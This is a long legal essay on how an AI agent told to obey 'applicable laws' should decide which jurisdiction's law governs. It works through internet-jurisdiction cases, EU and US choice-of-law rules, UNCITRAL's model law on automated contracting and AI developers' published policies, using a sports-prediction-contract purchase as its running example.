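Yahoo, a Californian company, ran an auction site where people sold Nazi memorabilia. French law makes it an offence to display such objects. Two French associations, the League Against Racism and Antisemitism (LICRA) and the Union of French Jewish Students, sued in Paris, and in May 2000 Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez ordered Yahoo to block access to the auctions from France. Yahoo objected that it served mainly Americans from American servers, that the US constitution would prevent enforcement in the United States, and that no technology could do what the order required.

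The County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000) rejected these objections in November. The court found that the display took place in France and harmed the associations there. It also found that Yahoo knew it had French visitors, because its auction site showed them advertisements in French. The court held that it could make the order even if enforcing it in the United States would be difficult.

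Three experts examined the technical objection: Ben Laurie, François Wallon and Vinton Cerf, who had helped design the internet's basic protocols. The French association of access providers told them that 20.57% of its members' connections used IP addresses that could not be identified as French. Its members served 87% of home users. Multiplying 87% by the remaining 79.43% gives 69%, and the experts estimated that a website could correctly identify about 70% of users in France. AOL's French customers were among the exceptions because their connections appeared to come from Virginia, as the order from the agent's browser does in the football example.

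Laurie and Wallon proposed asking users with ambiguous addresses to declare their nationality on their honour. They thought that this and the address check together would catch almost 90%, which would require about two thirds of the users whom the address check missed to answer honestly. Cerf doubted that this was feasible. Users could lie, some would consider the question an invasion of privacy, and the site would have to ask people all over the world because of one French order.

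Gomez noted that Cerf had accepted the 70% estimate at the hearing, and that Yahoo could hardly call the technology crude when it used it to target advertising. He added that even if Yahoo could not tell where a bidder was, it would know the delivery address and could stop the sale of an object going to France. Yahoo had three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs for each day of delay.

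The order was less precise about whom it covered. The experts understood it to mean users "of French nationality or calling from French territory", and the judge in effect treated a declaration of nationality as a declaration of location. But nationality and location can differ, as they do for a French citizen in New York or an American tourist in Paris. A developer who writes "French users" into an agent's constraint would create the same ambiguity.

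Enforcement was as uncertain as Yahoo had predicted. A US trial court refused to uphold the French order in 2001, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in 2004 because the trial court lacked jurisdiction over the French associations. Both rulings are in the case file published by EFF, a digital rights group. A larger Ninth Circuit panel ended the case in 2006 without settling whether the order was enforceable. By then, Yahoo had removed most Nazi items from its auctions for everyone.

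### Gutnick and the place where an article does harm

In *Dow Jones v. Gutnick* (2002), the High Court of Australia had to decide where an online article defames someone. Joseph Gutnick, a Melbourne businessman, sued over a story from *Barron's* magazine that Dow Jones had placed on servers in New Jersey. The site had about 550,000 subscribers, about 1,700 of whom had paid with Australian credit cards.

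Dow Jones argued that the law of the place of upload should apply, so that a publisher would have only one set of rules to learn. The court instead applied the law of Victoria, the state that includes Melbourne, because an article damages a reputation only when somebody reads it. Subscribers had downloaded the story in Victoria, and Gutnick was suing over the damage to his reputation there. Dow Jones warned that publishers would have to consider the law of every country from Afghanistan to Zimbabwe. The judges found this unrealistic, because a publisher who knows whom an article is about can usually tell which defamation law that person would rely on.

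The case is awkward for the location view because an agent could act for either the reader or the publisher. If it retrieves the article for a user in Melbourne, the law of Victoria applies, as the High Court held. If it publishes the article for a user in New Jersey, New Jersey law applies, which is the rule Dow Jones argued for unsuccessfully. In the internet cases, "the user" usually means the person receiving the material, but an agent's user may be the sender.

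### From Calder to Briskin

The American cases mostly concern personal jurisdiction, a court's power over a particular defendant, rather than choice of law. But they contain the most detailed American account of what it means for a business to target a state.

In *Calder v. Jones* (1984), the actress Shirley Jones sued in California over a *National Enquirer* story written and edited in Florida. The Supreme Court allowed the suit because California was the focus of both the story and the harm. Under the three-part test that the Ninth Circuit derives from *Calder*, the defendant must commit an intentional act, aim it expressly at the state, and cause harm that the defendant knows someone will suffer there.

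In 1997 a federal court in Pennsylvania tried to adapt the law of jurisdiction to websites. Zippo, a Pennsylvania lighter maker, had sued a Californian news service that used the same name and had about 3,000 subscribers in Pennsylvania. The court described a sliding scale, from pages that only display information, which do not justify jurisdiction, to sites that make contracts with people in the state, which do. For sites in between, the answer depends on how interactive and commercial they are. The news service had sold subscriptions in Pennsylvania, so the suit could proceed. The scale is less useful today because almost every commercial site is interactive.

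Sales of goods are an easier case than data because goods are delivered to a physical address. Jenner & Block's *Ninth Circuit Considers Personal Jurisdiction Over Online Businesses* describes a 2023 ruling that a seller aims its conduct at a state when it sells a product through an interactive website and has it delivered there.

Brandon Briskin bought fitness clothing from an online shop in 2019 while in California. Shopify, the Canadian company that processed the transaction, allegedly put tracking software on his phone and collected his personal data without consent. Shopify replied that it operated nationwide and was "agnostic as to the location" of the people whose data it gathered, according to Duane Morris' *En Banc Ninth Circuit Decision Could Significantly Increase Possible Forums*. A three-judge panel agreed that Shopify had not targeted California.

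In *Briskin v. Shopify, Inc* (2025), a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision. A plaintiff no longer has to show that a company treated one state differently from the others. The majority reasoned that otherwise a company could direct its business at all fifty states and escape jurisdiction in each of them. According to Reed Smith's *Ninth Circuit overrules differential targeting personal jurisdiction standard*, the court also relied on the allegation that Shopify knew from geolocation where its customers were before, or shortly after, it installed the software. The dissent called the result a "traveling cookie rule" because the company could be sued wherever a customer carries the phone.

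*Ninth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Internet Personal Jurisdiction Law* (Goldman, 2025) criticized the decision. In *The Ninth Circuit Wrecked Internet Jurisdiction Law…And For What?*, Goldman later asked whether aiming everywhere differs from aiming nowhere, and how Shopify could avoid jurisdiction in California at all. In January 2026 the trial judge dismissed Briskin's claims, with a chance to amend them, because nothing in the complaint showed that practices Shopify disclosed in 2021 were already in place in 2019. Goldman treats this as proof that the allegations were false, but the judge found only that they lacked support. The jurisdictional rule remains in force despite the dismissal.

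Other courts may not follow it. Freshfields' *If You're Everywhere, Can You Be Sued Anywhere?* (2026) describes an apparent split between the Ninth and Third Circuits, which also disagree about Kalshi. Meta (2026) asked the Supreme Court to hear a related case from Vermont, noting that the justices have never decided how a company's virtual presence counts as contact with a state.

### Directing a business at a country in Europe

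European consumer law also depends on where a business aims its activity, but courts judge this by outward signs. The Court of Justice of the European Union set out the test in 2010 in two joined cases, *Pammer* and *Hotel Alpenhof*. Peter Pammer, who lived in Austria, booked a voyage on a German company's freighter through an intermediary's website. He found that the ship did not match the description, refused to board and sued in Austria for a refund. Oliver Heller, who lived in Germany, found the Hotel Alpenhof in Austria online, stayed there and left without paying. The hotel sued in Austria, and Heller argued that the courts of his home country should hear the case because he was a consumer.

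Under the EU regulation, both consumers could rely on their home courts if the business had "directed" its activities to their country. The court ruled that this requires evidence that, before the contract was made, the trader had in mind doing business with consumers in that country. A website that people there can open is not enough by itself. National courts weigh the relevant signs together, including an international dialling code, travel directions from abroad, a foreign language or currency, a domain name from outside the trader's own country, mentions of foreign customers, and payments to a search engine to reach people in a particular country.

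The EU's rules on which law governs a consumer contract use the same idea. If a trader directs its business to the consumer's country, the law of the consumer's habitual residence generally protects that consumer. This rule helps people who shop from home, but it gives much less support to a constraint based on the user's current location, because a German on holiday in Spain still has a habitual residence in Germany.

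### How good a geoblock has to be

If the law of the user's location applies, a service can comply by blocking users in places where the service would be illegal. Two copyright cases show what happens when this blocking fails.

Telewizja Polska, Poland's public broadcaster, gave a Canadian company, Spanski Enterprises, the exclusive right to show certain programmes in North and South America. The broadcaster was supposed to geoblock them on its own website, but 51 episodes played for viewers in the United States, and the trial court found that employees had removed the block. On appeal, the broadcaster argued that US copyright law did not apply because it had acted only in Poland. In 2018 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected that argument and upheld the award of about $3 million. It held that a broadcaster that sends a programme from a foreign server to an American screen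 performs it in the United States. Because the block had been removed, the judges did not have to decide whether a broadcaster is liable when a viewer gets round a working one.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Anne Frank Fonds v Anne Frank Stichting* (2026) concerned a website that restricted access by location. Anne Frank's manuscripts are in the public domain in Belgium, but Dutch copyright protects part of them until 2037. In 2021 the Anne Frank Foundation and two partners published a free scholarly edition online. The website blocked Dutch IP addresses and required everyone else to click a box declaring that they were in a permitted country. The Anne Frank Fund, which owns the copyright, objected that people in the Netherlands could still reach the site through a virtual private network (VPN), a service that makes a connection appear to come from another place.

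The court ruled on July 9, 2026, that a geoblock can be enough even if users can bypass it with a VPN. Someone who publishes such a work must take "effective" measures to keep out users in the country where copyright still applies. A geoblock is effective if it is "state of the art". National judges should consider whether the measure suits its purpose, what the alternatives cost, and how much each would burden people who may lawfully read the work. If the possibility of bypassing a geoblock with a VPN made every block inadequate, Dutch copyright would in practice restrict readers in Belgium too.

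The declaration did not count as an effective measure because it depends entirely on the user's honesty. In Paris, the experts had expected similar declarations to raise the success rate from 70% to almost 90%. The Court of Justice of the European Union set no minimum percentage and left the Dutch Supreme Court to decide whether this block was state of the art. If it was not, the publisher would be responsible for the infringement, rather than the VPN provider, which offers a lawful tool.

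The standard will rise as technology improves. APNIC Labs' *Where are you?* describes some early methods of matching IP addresses to places as "little more than piecemeal guesswork", and a publisher could not rely on them now. The ruling also concerns a free website, and the court rejected password logins partly because they would deprive the public of open access. An exchange such as Kalshi could not rely on that argument because it already requires customers to log in and prove who they are, and a gambling regulator can demand more than an IP check.

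### Three tests, and how an agent complicates them

The cases combine three tests that a developer should keep separate: where the user is, where the harm falls, and whom the service targets. The County Court of Paris could use all three because each pointed to France, but in the football purchase they do not all point to the same jurisdiction.

| Test | State it selects | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Where the user is | Nevada | The user gives the instruction there |
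| Where the harm falls | New Jersey or Nevada | The household that loses money is in New Jersey, but the unlicensed betting that Nevada wants to prevent takes place in Nevada |
| Whom the exchange aimed at | New Jersey | The exchange accepts customers there and refuses customers in Nevada |

The user of an ordinary website chooses both the goal and the business to deal with, whereas an agent often chooses whom to deal with in pursuing the user's goal, which affects all three tests.

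Suppose the user in Las Vegas says only, "Put $60 on the team to win." The agent might consider Kalshi, an offshore bookmaker or a licensed Nevada sportsbook. The user's location is the same in each case, but Nevada law treats the three differently. The agent therefore has to apply the constraint after it finds a counterparty and before it commits the user. At that point it can also tell the user that a nearby sportsbook may lawfully take the bet, which is more useful than refusing.

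The counterparty has a similar problem, because it sees the agent's connection rather than the user's. Suppose a user in Amsterdam asks an agent running in a Belgian data centre to fetch the Anne Frank manuscripts. The geoblock lets the agent through, and the website displays the declaration "I am accessing the website from one of the public domain countries", which is true of the server but not the user. Under the Court of Justice of the European Union's reasoning, the publisher has probably done enough. The agent's developer is in a weaker position than a VPN provider, because the agent finds the work, answers the declaration and delivers the text. The judgment does not cover that case. A developer who follows the location view should have the agent answer such questions based on the user's location.

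Harm is harder to foresee when an agent chooses where to act. Suppose a user in Nevada asks an agent to sell a collection of war souvenirs for the best price, and the agent lists a swastika armband on a marketplace open to buyers in France. Under a rule based on the user's location, the agent follows only Nevada law, but displaying the armband may be an offence in France, where the user never thought of doing business. The reassurance that the Australian judges gave Dow Jones does not help here, because the user has no idea who will see the listing. The agent is better placed to notice the problem, since it knows which marketplace it chose and where that marketplace ships, but a constraint based only on the user's location gives it no reason to check.

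The test of whether a business directs its activity at a country depends on signs that people read. A small Austrian hotel with a website only in German, prices in euros and no international dialling code has not obviously directed its business at France. An agent can still translate the page, book a room for a user in Lyon and report back in French. The user may assume that French consumer law applies, even though the hotel has never sought French customers. Under *Pammer*, the hotel has a good argument that it owes the user no more than Austrian law requires. Because the agent makes every website equally easy to use, the user misses the signs that would have warned them. The agent could warn the user before booking that the hotel does not appear to seek customers in France.

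Courts can also consider whom the agent's developer targeted. Dechert reports that a federal court in California exercised jurisdiction over a Missouri bank that had sent a Californian's disputed data to credit agencies. The court read *Briskin* to mean that automated processes can count as intentional acts. If other courts agree, a developer will not avoid jurisdiction by showing that no employee chose the customer or the state.

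### What the location rule does with the football contract

The location rule gives a defensible answer in the football purchase because Nevada's wagering statutes also depend on where the bettor is. If the user flies home to Newark and repeats the instruction, the rule permits the purchase while the injunction against New Jersey lasts.

The law of the user's location fits closely here because the statute restricts the conduct of the user giving the instruction. Much consumer protection law also follows the user's residence, but much defamation and copyright law protects someone other than the user. If the same user in Nevada asks the agent to post a false accusation of fraud against a Melbourne trader, Nevada law is a poor guide to what the agent may publish.

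The developer's own exposure is more complicated. *Briskin* binds federal trial courts in Nevada as well as in California. To apply the location rule, the agent must find out that the user is in Nevada, and that kind of knowledge counted against Shopify. A developer that collects no location data cannot follow the rule. A developer is probably in the worst position if its agent reads the phone's location and buys the contract anyway. If the agent reads the location and refuses, the developer can at least argue, as the publishers of the Anne Frank manuscripts did, that a working block shows whom the service was not meant to reach.

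## The view that one law should be fixed in advance

A developer can also get rid of the word "applicable" by naming a law instead of a place:

> The agent may place an order unless New York law forbids it.

Under this constraint, the agent applies the same rules to users in Las Vegas, Newark and Amsterdam, so it doesn't need to determine that the user is in Nevada. The rules also stay the same if the agent's browser moves to another data centre.

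The main attraction of fixing one law in advance is that people can know the rules beforehand. A lawyer can study one state's law thoroughly, and a developer can turn it into test cases with known answers to run before each release. If the law depends on location, each state needs its own tests, and an agent that passes them all may still get a user's location wrong. A fixed law also suits delayed orders, because the same law covers the instruction and the purchase even if the user has traveled to another state in between. And the agent doesn't need to read the phone's location, which some users would rather keep private.

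Dow Jones wanted this certainty when it asked the Australian court to apply the law of the place of upload. It lost, but parties to contracts routinely fix the governing law in advance. A developer can use the law named in a contract or the law of the supplier's home state.

### A law named in the contract

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 593/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), usually called Rome I, determines which law governs a contract in the courts of every EU country except Denmark. Article 3 lets the parties choose the law, a freedom that is "one of the cornerstones" of the system according to the preamble. They may choose the law of a country outside the EU, choose a law for only part of the contract, or change their choice later. If they make no choice, the default under Article 4 for most services is the law of the country where the provider has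 its habitual residence.

Among other limits, if everything else about the deal is in one country, the parties can't use a foreign law to escape that country's non-waivable rules, which a contract cannot exclude. For example, if two Parisians choose Nevada law for a kitchen renovation, France's non-waivable rules still apply.

Article 6 lets the parties to a consumer contract choose a law, but the consumer keeps the non-waivable protections of their own country if the business operates there or directs its activities there. Amazon's Luxembourg company used standard terms that applied Luxembourg law to sales to customers in Austria. In 2016 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that such a clause is unfair if it gives consumers the false impression that only the chosen law applies. An agent that relied on the clause and ignored Austrian law would wrongly treat Luxembourg law as the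 only law that applies.

The European Union's exceptions to Article 6 support the case for a fixed law. The article does not cover the rights that make up a financial instrument, or contracts concluded on certain multilateral trading systems. According to the preamble, different laws could otherwise apply to each instrument in the same issue, and traders could no longer treat the instruments as interchangeable. The same reasoning fits an exchange like Kalshi, where a buyer in Newark can resell a football contract to someone in Chicago at the market price only if both would hold the same rights.

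Article 9 concerns "overriding mandatory provisions", rules that a country regards as crucial to its public interests and applies whatever law governs the contract. A court always applies its own country's overriding mandatory provisions. It may also give effect to those of the country where the parties must perform the contract, if those provisions make performance unlawful. For example, a Belgian company might agree, in a contract governed by English law, to deliver chemicals to a country that bans their import. A Belgian court could take the ban into account even though it is not part of English law.

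A user may never see the terms that their agent accepts, so it is unclear whether they consented. Under Article 10, a person can rely on the law of their country of residence to show that they did not consent, if it would be unreasonable to judge their conduct by the law chosen in the contract. A user living in France whose agent accepted New York law could try this argument.

### The same clause in an American court

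Most US courts follow section 187 of the Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws. They apply the parties' chosen law to any issue the parties could have settled by writing a term about it. They also apply it to other issues, with two exceptions. The first is when the chosen state has no substantial relationship to the parties or the deal and the parties had no other reasonable basis for choosing its law. The second is when the chosen law would violate a fundamental policy of another state that has a materially greater interest in the issue and whose law would have governed if the parties had not chosen one.

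New York gives parties to large deals more freedom. A statute lets them choose New York law for most contracts worth at least $250,000, even if the deal has no connection with the state. The $60 football order is far too small to qualify, but a court would probably still find a substantial relationship because the exchange is in New York.

A court can refuse to apply the law that a contract chooses, as it did in a case against the lender CashCall. CashCall offered high-interest loans through Western Sky, a company on the Cheyenne River Sioux reservation in South Dakota, under agreements that chose tribal law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, sued. In 2016 a federal judge in California found that CashCall was the real lender and that the tribe therefore had no substantial relationship to the loans. The judge instead applied the law of the borrowers' home states,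 and in many of those states the loans were wholly or partly void. The Ninth Circuit agreed in 2022.

CashCall's clause failed under the ordinary rules of contract. Even a valid clause is no defence against a gambling prosecutor, because the prosecutor is neither a party to the contract nor enforcing it. The European Union draws a similar boundary by limiting Rome I to contractual obligations in civil and commercial matters and excluding "revenue, customs or administrative matters".

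### What the United Nations texts settle

A contract clause can at least make the location of the agent's machine less important. The UN Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts (2005) does the same even where the contract has no such clause. Under Article 6, a company does not have a place of business somewhere merely because the equipment behind its information system is there, or because others can reach the system from there. Nor does using a domain name or email address linked to a country create a presumption that the company's place of business is there. If a person has no place of business, the convention uses their habitual residence. It treats a message as sent from the sender's place of business, wherever the server is.

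Applying the same approach to the football purchase would remove Virginia from the list of five states, because its only connection is a rented browser. The convention doesn't cover the purchase because it excludes contracts for personal, family or household purposes and transactions on a regulated exchange. But most US states have adopted a similar rule for electronic records in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which normally treats a private person's message as sent from their residence. The user in Las Vegas lives in New Jersey, so a rule that excludes Virginia can still select New Jersey rather than Nevada, where the user is.

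UNCITRAL (2025), the UN commission on international trade law, deals more directly with software that makes contracts. Its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024, is a template that binds nobody until a state enacts it. Under Article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed what the system did. Article 7 attributes the system's action to a person. The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding who that is. If they don't, the action is attributed to whoever used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. The accompanying guide lists factors that may help identify this person, such as who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated and who benefited from the action.

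On these factors, the football order would probably count as the user's, because the user gave the instruction and would receive the winnings. States may also enact an optional article on unexpected actions. Under that article, if the agent ordered $60,000 of contracts when the user had asked for $60, the exchange could not rely on the order as long as the user could not reasonably have expected it and the exchange knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

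The model law does not specify a governing law, and it leaves mandatory law and liability to each state's other rules. During the negotiations, delegates considered requiring the operator of an automated system to ensure that it complied with "applicable laws", a duty that closely resembles the developer's original constraint. They dropped the idea as they shifted their focus from the operator, who may be a third party, to the parties to the contract. UNCITRAL instead adopted a narrower rule in Article 10, under which a party cannot escape the consequences of breaking a law solely because it used an automated system, but the party still has to find out which law the agent might break.

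According to the guide, businesses were using automated contracting mainly for routine, low-risk transactions within agreed frameworks, such as online platforms. Naming one law works best in these cases. If two companies let their agents reorder printer paper under a framework agreement governed by New York law, nearly every likely dispute will concern price, quality or delivery, matters the companies are free to settle between themselves.

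### The supplier's home law in the European Union

A contract clause binds only those who agree to it, but a legislature can make the supplier's home law bind regulators too. The EU did this for online services in the e-Commerce Directive of 2000. Under Article 3, each member state supervises providers established on its territory, and other member states may not restrict their services for reasons that fall within the directive's "coordinated field", which covers requirements for starting and running an online service, including rules on advertising, contracts and liability. An Irish company can therefore serve customers in Austria without learning every Austrian rule of this kind.

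The directive also prevents a company from choosing its home state by renting a server there. A provider is established where it pursues an economic activity for an indefinite period, and having technical equipment in a place is not enough. In *eDate Advertising* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the directive does not require courts to treat the home state's law as the governing law. They may apply another law, but within the coordinated field they must not hold the provider to stricter requirements than its home state does, unless an exception applies.

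The home-state rule has substantial exceptions, including copyright, the parties' freedom to choose a law and the obligations in consumer contracts. A member state may also act against "a given information society service" that threatens public policy, public health, public security or consumers. Except in urgent cases, it must first ask the home state to act, and then notify that state and the European Commission.

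In *Google Ireland v KommAustria* (C-376/22), the court ruled in November 2023 that a state cannot use this exception to pass a general law. Austria had required large communication platforms, wherever they were established, to set up a system for reporting illegal content and to publish reports on how they handled complaints. Google, Meta and TikTok objected that their European companies were established in Ireland. The court reasoned that a general rule for a whole category of services is not a measure against "a given" service, and that if every member state could pass such rules, providers would again have to follow the laws of all of them.

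This gives a developer much of the certainty expected from fixing the law in advance, but it depends on an agreement among states that also share many minimum standards and a common court. It wouldn't cover the football purchase even if all the parties were European, because the directive excludes gambling for money.

### Abortion shield laws

American states have no such agreement on abortion. After the US Supreme Court ended the federal right to abortion in 2022, several states passed shield laws to protect people who provide or help with care that is lawful there. Some of these laws, including those of Massachusetts and New York, also protect doctors who prescribe abortion pills online to patients in other states. In effect, they treat the doctor's location as the one that matters. Texas law instead uses the patient's location, so a doctor elsewhere who treats a patient in Texas is practising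 medicine in Texas and needs permission.

Texas sued Margaret Carpenter, a New York doctor, in December 2024, alleging that she had prescribed abortion pills to a woman near Dallas. Carpenter did not appear in court, and in February 2025 a Texas judge ordered her to pay more than $100,000 and to stop prescribing abortion pills to Texans. When Texas tried to enforce the judgment in New York, a county clerk refused to file it. Texas asked a New York court to compel the clerk, but a trial judge dismissed the request in late 2025, so Texas still could not collect in New York as of the end of that year.

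American states must normally honour one another's judgments, but the Supreme Court held in *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892) that this duty does not extend to penal judgments, which punish an offence against the state rather than compensate a private person. New York can argue that a fine payable to Texas is penal, Texas can reply that a civil court issued the judgment, and the Supreme Court could eventually have to decide. Texas has also passed a law that lets private citizens sue people who send abortion pills into the state, for at least $100,000. A judgment won by a private plaintiff may be harder to dismiss as penal, although most of the money need not compensate anyone for an injury.

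Carpenter also faces criminal charges in Louisiana over another prescription. New York's governor refused to extradite the doctor. The constitutional duty to extradite covers people who flee from the state that charges them, and Louisiana does not allege that Carpenter was there. But Carpenter could lose this protection by traveling to a state with a less sympathetic governor.

A shield law, like the EU's rule, gives priority to the provider's home, but Texas and Louisiana never accepted it. Similarly, an AI developer in New York that relied on home law alone might be safe from enforcement there while its employees, customers and assets elsewhere were not.

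### What AI developers' own rules do

OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to take account of the law, but neither names one state's law as the standard.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* has had a rule headed "Comply with applicable laws" since its first version, which told the assistant not to "promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity". In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, Mowshowitz objected that this was not the law, "at least in the United States", thereby judging the rule by American law. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the second version listed the heading among the platform rules, which ranked above instructions from developers and users.

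This ranking limits what a developer can fix. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI placed the prohibition on violating laws at "root" level, which no developer can override. A developer who instructs an OpenAI model to follow only New York law therefore does not release it from Nevada law where that applies. According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 revision left the order of authority essentially unchanged. It added that a model should not get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly, so an agent that may not place the football order should not pass it to another agent in a more lenient state. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* also asks models to use good judgment where their instructions don't address a situation, which is closer to weighing the law than to fixing it in advance.

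OpenAI's contracts fix a law for some purposes. In 2025, its terms for users outside Europe applied California law to disputes over the terms. But OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) warn that the company's rules are "no substitute for legal requirements". ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, also records a clause in OpenAI's European terms that requires users to comply with "all applicable laws", which leaves users to work out which laws apply.

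Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. It lists following relevant laws among the habits of a conscientious professional. It also prohibits Claude from helping the businesses that deploy it take clearly illegal actions against their users, such as unlawful discrimination or breaches of consumer protection law. "Relevant" is no more specific than "applicable" about which laws count, but "clearly" limits the prohibition to cases in which a dispute over jurisdiction is less likely to matter.

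Developers are much more specific when they decide whom to serve. In 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month after the Italian data protection authority ordered it to stop processing the data of people there. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, a family of downloadable models, did not allow individuals living in the EU or companies based there to use the versions that handle images. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its regional restrictions to companies operating anywhere that are more than half owned by firms based in unsupported regions such as China.

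| Practice | What it depends on | View it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's choice of California law | The terms of the contract | One law fixed by contract |
| The ChatGPT block in Italy | Where the user appears to be | The law of the user's location |
| The Llama 3.2 licence | Where the customer lives or is based | Closest to the EU's consumer rule, which follows residence |
| Anthropic's ownership rule | Who owns the customer | The supplier's home rules, applied abroad |

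The ownership rule is the best example of a limit that doesn't depend on guessing where a customer is. A subsidiary in Singapore cannot avoid it by changing its IP address. The company still has to find out who owns its customers, which can be difficult when shareholders use other companies to hide their ownership.

### Would suppliers move to lenient states?

If a service is governed by the law of the supplier's home, suppliers have a reason to choose a permissive home. This has happened with credit cards. In *Marquette National Bank v. First of Omaha Service Corp.* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that a national bank in Nebraska could charge cardholders in Minnesota the interest that Nebraska allowed, even though Minnesota had a lower limit. South Dakota then removed its own limits, and Citibank moved its card business there from New York. Minnesota's voters could keep their limit on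 interest, but it no longer applied to what out-of-state banks charged them.

Defenders of home law can answer that the EU's version makes it harder for a provider to move to a state with lenient rules. The provider needs a real economic activity in its home state, shared standards reduce what it gains by moving, and other states can still act against a particular harmful service. This answer is persuasive for advertising rules or company disclosures, where the states involved want broadly similar things, but weak for gambling and abortion, where one state licenses what another punishes. An AI developer may also find it easier than a bank to move, since it needs no branches and its customers may not notice. And if an agent's home law governs what it may do, a user who dislikes Nevada's rules could pick an agent from another state.

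### The football contract under a fixed law

Fixing New York law in advance gives the agent one set of rules, so it no longer needs to know where its user is, but those rules give no clear answer about the football contract. In October 2025, New York's gambling regulator ordered Kalshi to stop offering sports contracts. Kalshi sued, raising the preemption argument, which the Second Circuit has not yet decided. The agent's developer therefore still has to guess how the dispute will end.

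The home-law version has another problem because the purchase has two suppliers, the exchange in New York and the agent's developer in California. If the agent follows California law, the Ninth Circuit's reasoning suggests that it should refuse the order, even for a user in Newark, where an injunction currently protects Kalshi. If the developer moves its office to New Jersey, the same agent could buy the same contract for a user in Las Vegas. Neither result has much to do with the betting that Nevada wants to prevent.

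Nevada's ban on sending a wager from within the state also doesn't depend on what the developer wrote. A developer can still keep the benefit of a fixed law by limiting it to the questions that a contract can settle:

> The agent may accept terms that choose New York law. Before placing an order, it must separately check whether gambling law forbids the order.

The first sentence is easy to test, and the agent can apply it to every user. The second again leaves the agent to decide whose gambling law to check.

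## The view that an agent should obey every law that may apply

Under the third view, an agent that must check gambling law but doesn't know which state's law covers an order should list every state whose law may cover it. The agent should go ahead only if none of those laws forbids the order.

The best argument for this rule is that nobody has to decide which law governs, which is the hardest question. An act that is lawful under every candidate law is lawful under whichever one turns out to govern. The agent doesn't have to predict a Supreme Court ruling, or choose between the law that applies at the user's home in New Jersey and the law that applies in a Las Vegas hotel room.

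To state the rule formally, take everything the agent could do next, including nothing. For each of n candidate laws, collect the acts which that law permits, and call these sets P1 to Pn. The agent may do only what lies in their intersection:

P1 ∩ P2 ∩ … ∩ Pn

An agent that obeys every law that may apply does only what all of those laws permit, so its acts are lawful under whichever of them governs. Each law added to the list leaves the agent with the same permitted acts or fewer.

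In a contract dispute, obeying every candidate law is a precaution against uncertainty about which one governs. With regulation, it can be necessary, because if the gambling statutes of Nevada and New Jersey both validly cover a purchase, the user may lawfully do only what both allow.

### A recorded call and a bank file

Suppose a user in New York asks an agent to phone a hotel in California and record the call. New York allows the recording if one party consents, while California requires the consent of everyone on a confidential call.

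| What the agent could do | New York law | California law |
|---|---|---|
| Record without telling the hotel | Permits | Forbids |
| Ask first, and record only if the hotel agrees | Permits | Permits |
| Call without recording | Permits | Permits |

The agent asks for consent before recording, and the user probably still gets the recording. The California Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), after brokers in Atlanta had secretly recorded calls with Californian clients, as Georgia law allowed. The court applied California law, partly because the brokers could follow it without breaking Georgia's. But it refused to award damages for past calls, since the firm might reasonably have relied on Georgia law.

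Suppose the agent manages a bank's records. A US court orders the bank to hand over a customer's file by Friday, but the file is at a branch in a country where disclosing it is a crime. The order requires what the other country's law forbids, so the intersection of what the two laws permit is empty. If the agent does nothing, the bank will breach the order when the deadline passes. Laws that conflict in this way impose opposed duties.

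If every law on the list only forbids things, the agent can comply with all of them by refusing the task. The laws can rule out every option only when at least one of them requires the agent's principal to act. A developer can therefore identify the risky tasks in advance by looking for duties to report, disclose, keep, delete or supply something.

### Why the list of laws is long

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, uses several connecting factors. Under Article 3, it covers a company established in the EU even if it processes the data elsewhere. It also covers a company outside the EU that offers goods or services to people in the EU, whatever their nationality, or monitors their behaviour there. If a retailer in Ohio has an agent email special offers to customers in Lyon, the retailer probably falls under the GDPR because of the offers. If the agent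 also tracks what those customers look at, the monitoring is probably a second ground.

The EU AI Act goes further, because Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers outside the EU if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". The test is where somebody uses the output, although *Governance by Design* (2026), a proposal for governing societies of AI agents, paraphrases the provision as covering systems that affect people in the EU. Suppose a consultant in Chicago asks an agent to rank job applicants in Illinois for a client in Munich. The consultant, the agent's servers and the applicants are all in the United States, but the client uses the ranking in Germany.

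This makes it hard for an agent to complete its list of laws that may apply before it acts, because the consultant may forward the ranking to Munich a month later. The Act's preamble refers to output "intended to be used in the Union", which suggests that an unexpected email would not make the Act apply, but the agent would still have to ask what the ranking is for.

Several laws from one jurisdiction can also apply to the same agent. The AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* notes that a recruitment agent also triggers the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. The paper recommends that providers start with an inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. This inventory would also be a sensible first step towards listing the laws that may apply.

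### Orders that cover the whole world

A long list of laws would be easier to manage if each law covered only what happened in the territory of the government that made it, but some courts have applied laws to events elsewhere.

Equustek, a small company in British Columbia, makes devices that let industrial machines communicate. It accused its distributor, Datalink, of relabelling Equustek's product and using Equustek's trade secrets to build a copy. Datalink ignored several court orders, left the country and kept selling online. Google removed more than 300 Datalink websites, but only from its Canadian search results, so in 2014 a judge ordered it to remove them from its results worldwide.

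The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order by seven votes to two in 2017. Because Google did business in British Columbia, the courts there could control its conduct anywhere if that was necessary to make an injunction effective. Law Times' *Injunction with worldwide effect* explains the court's reasoning that an order limited to Canada would not have prevented the harm, because the internet has no borders. The two dissenting judges doubted that a worldwide order would prevent it either, since buyers could find Datalink through other search engines, links or email.

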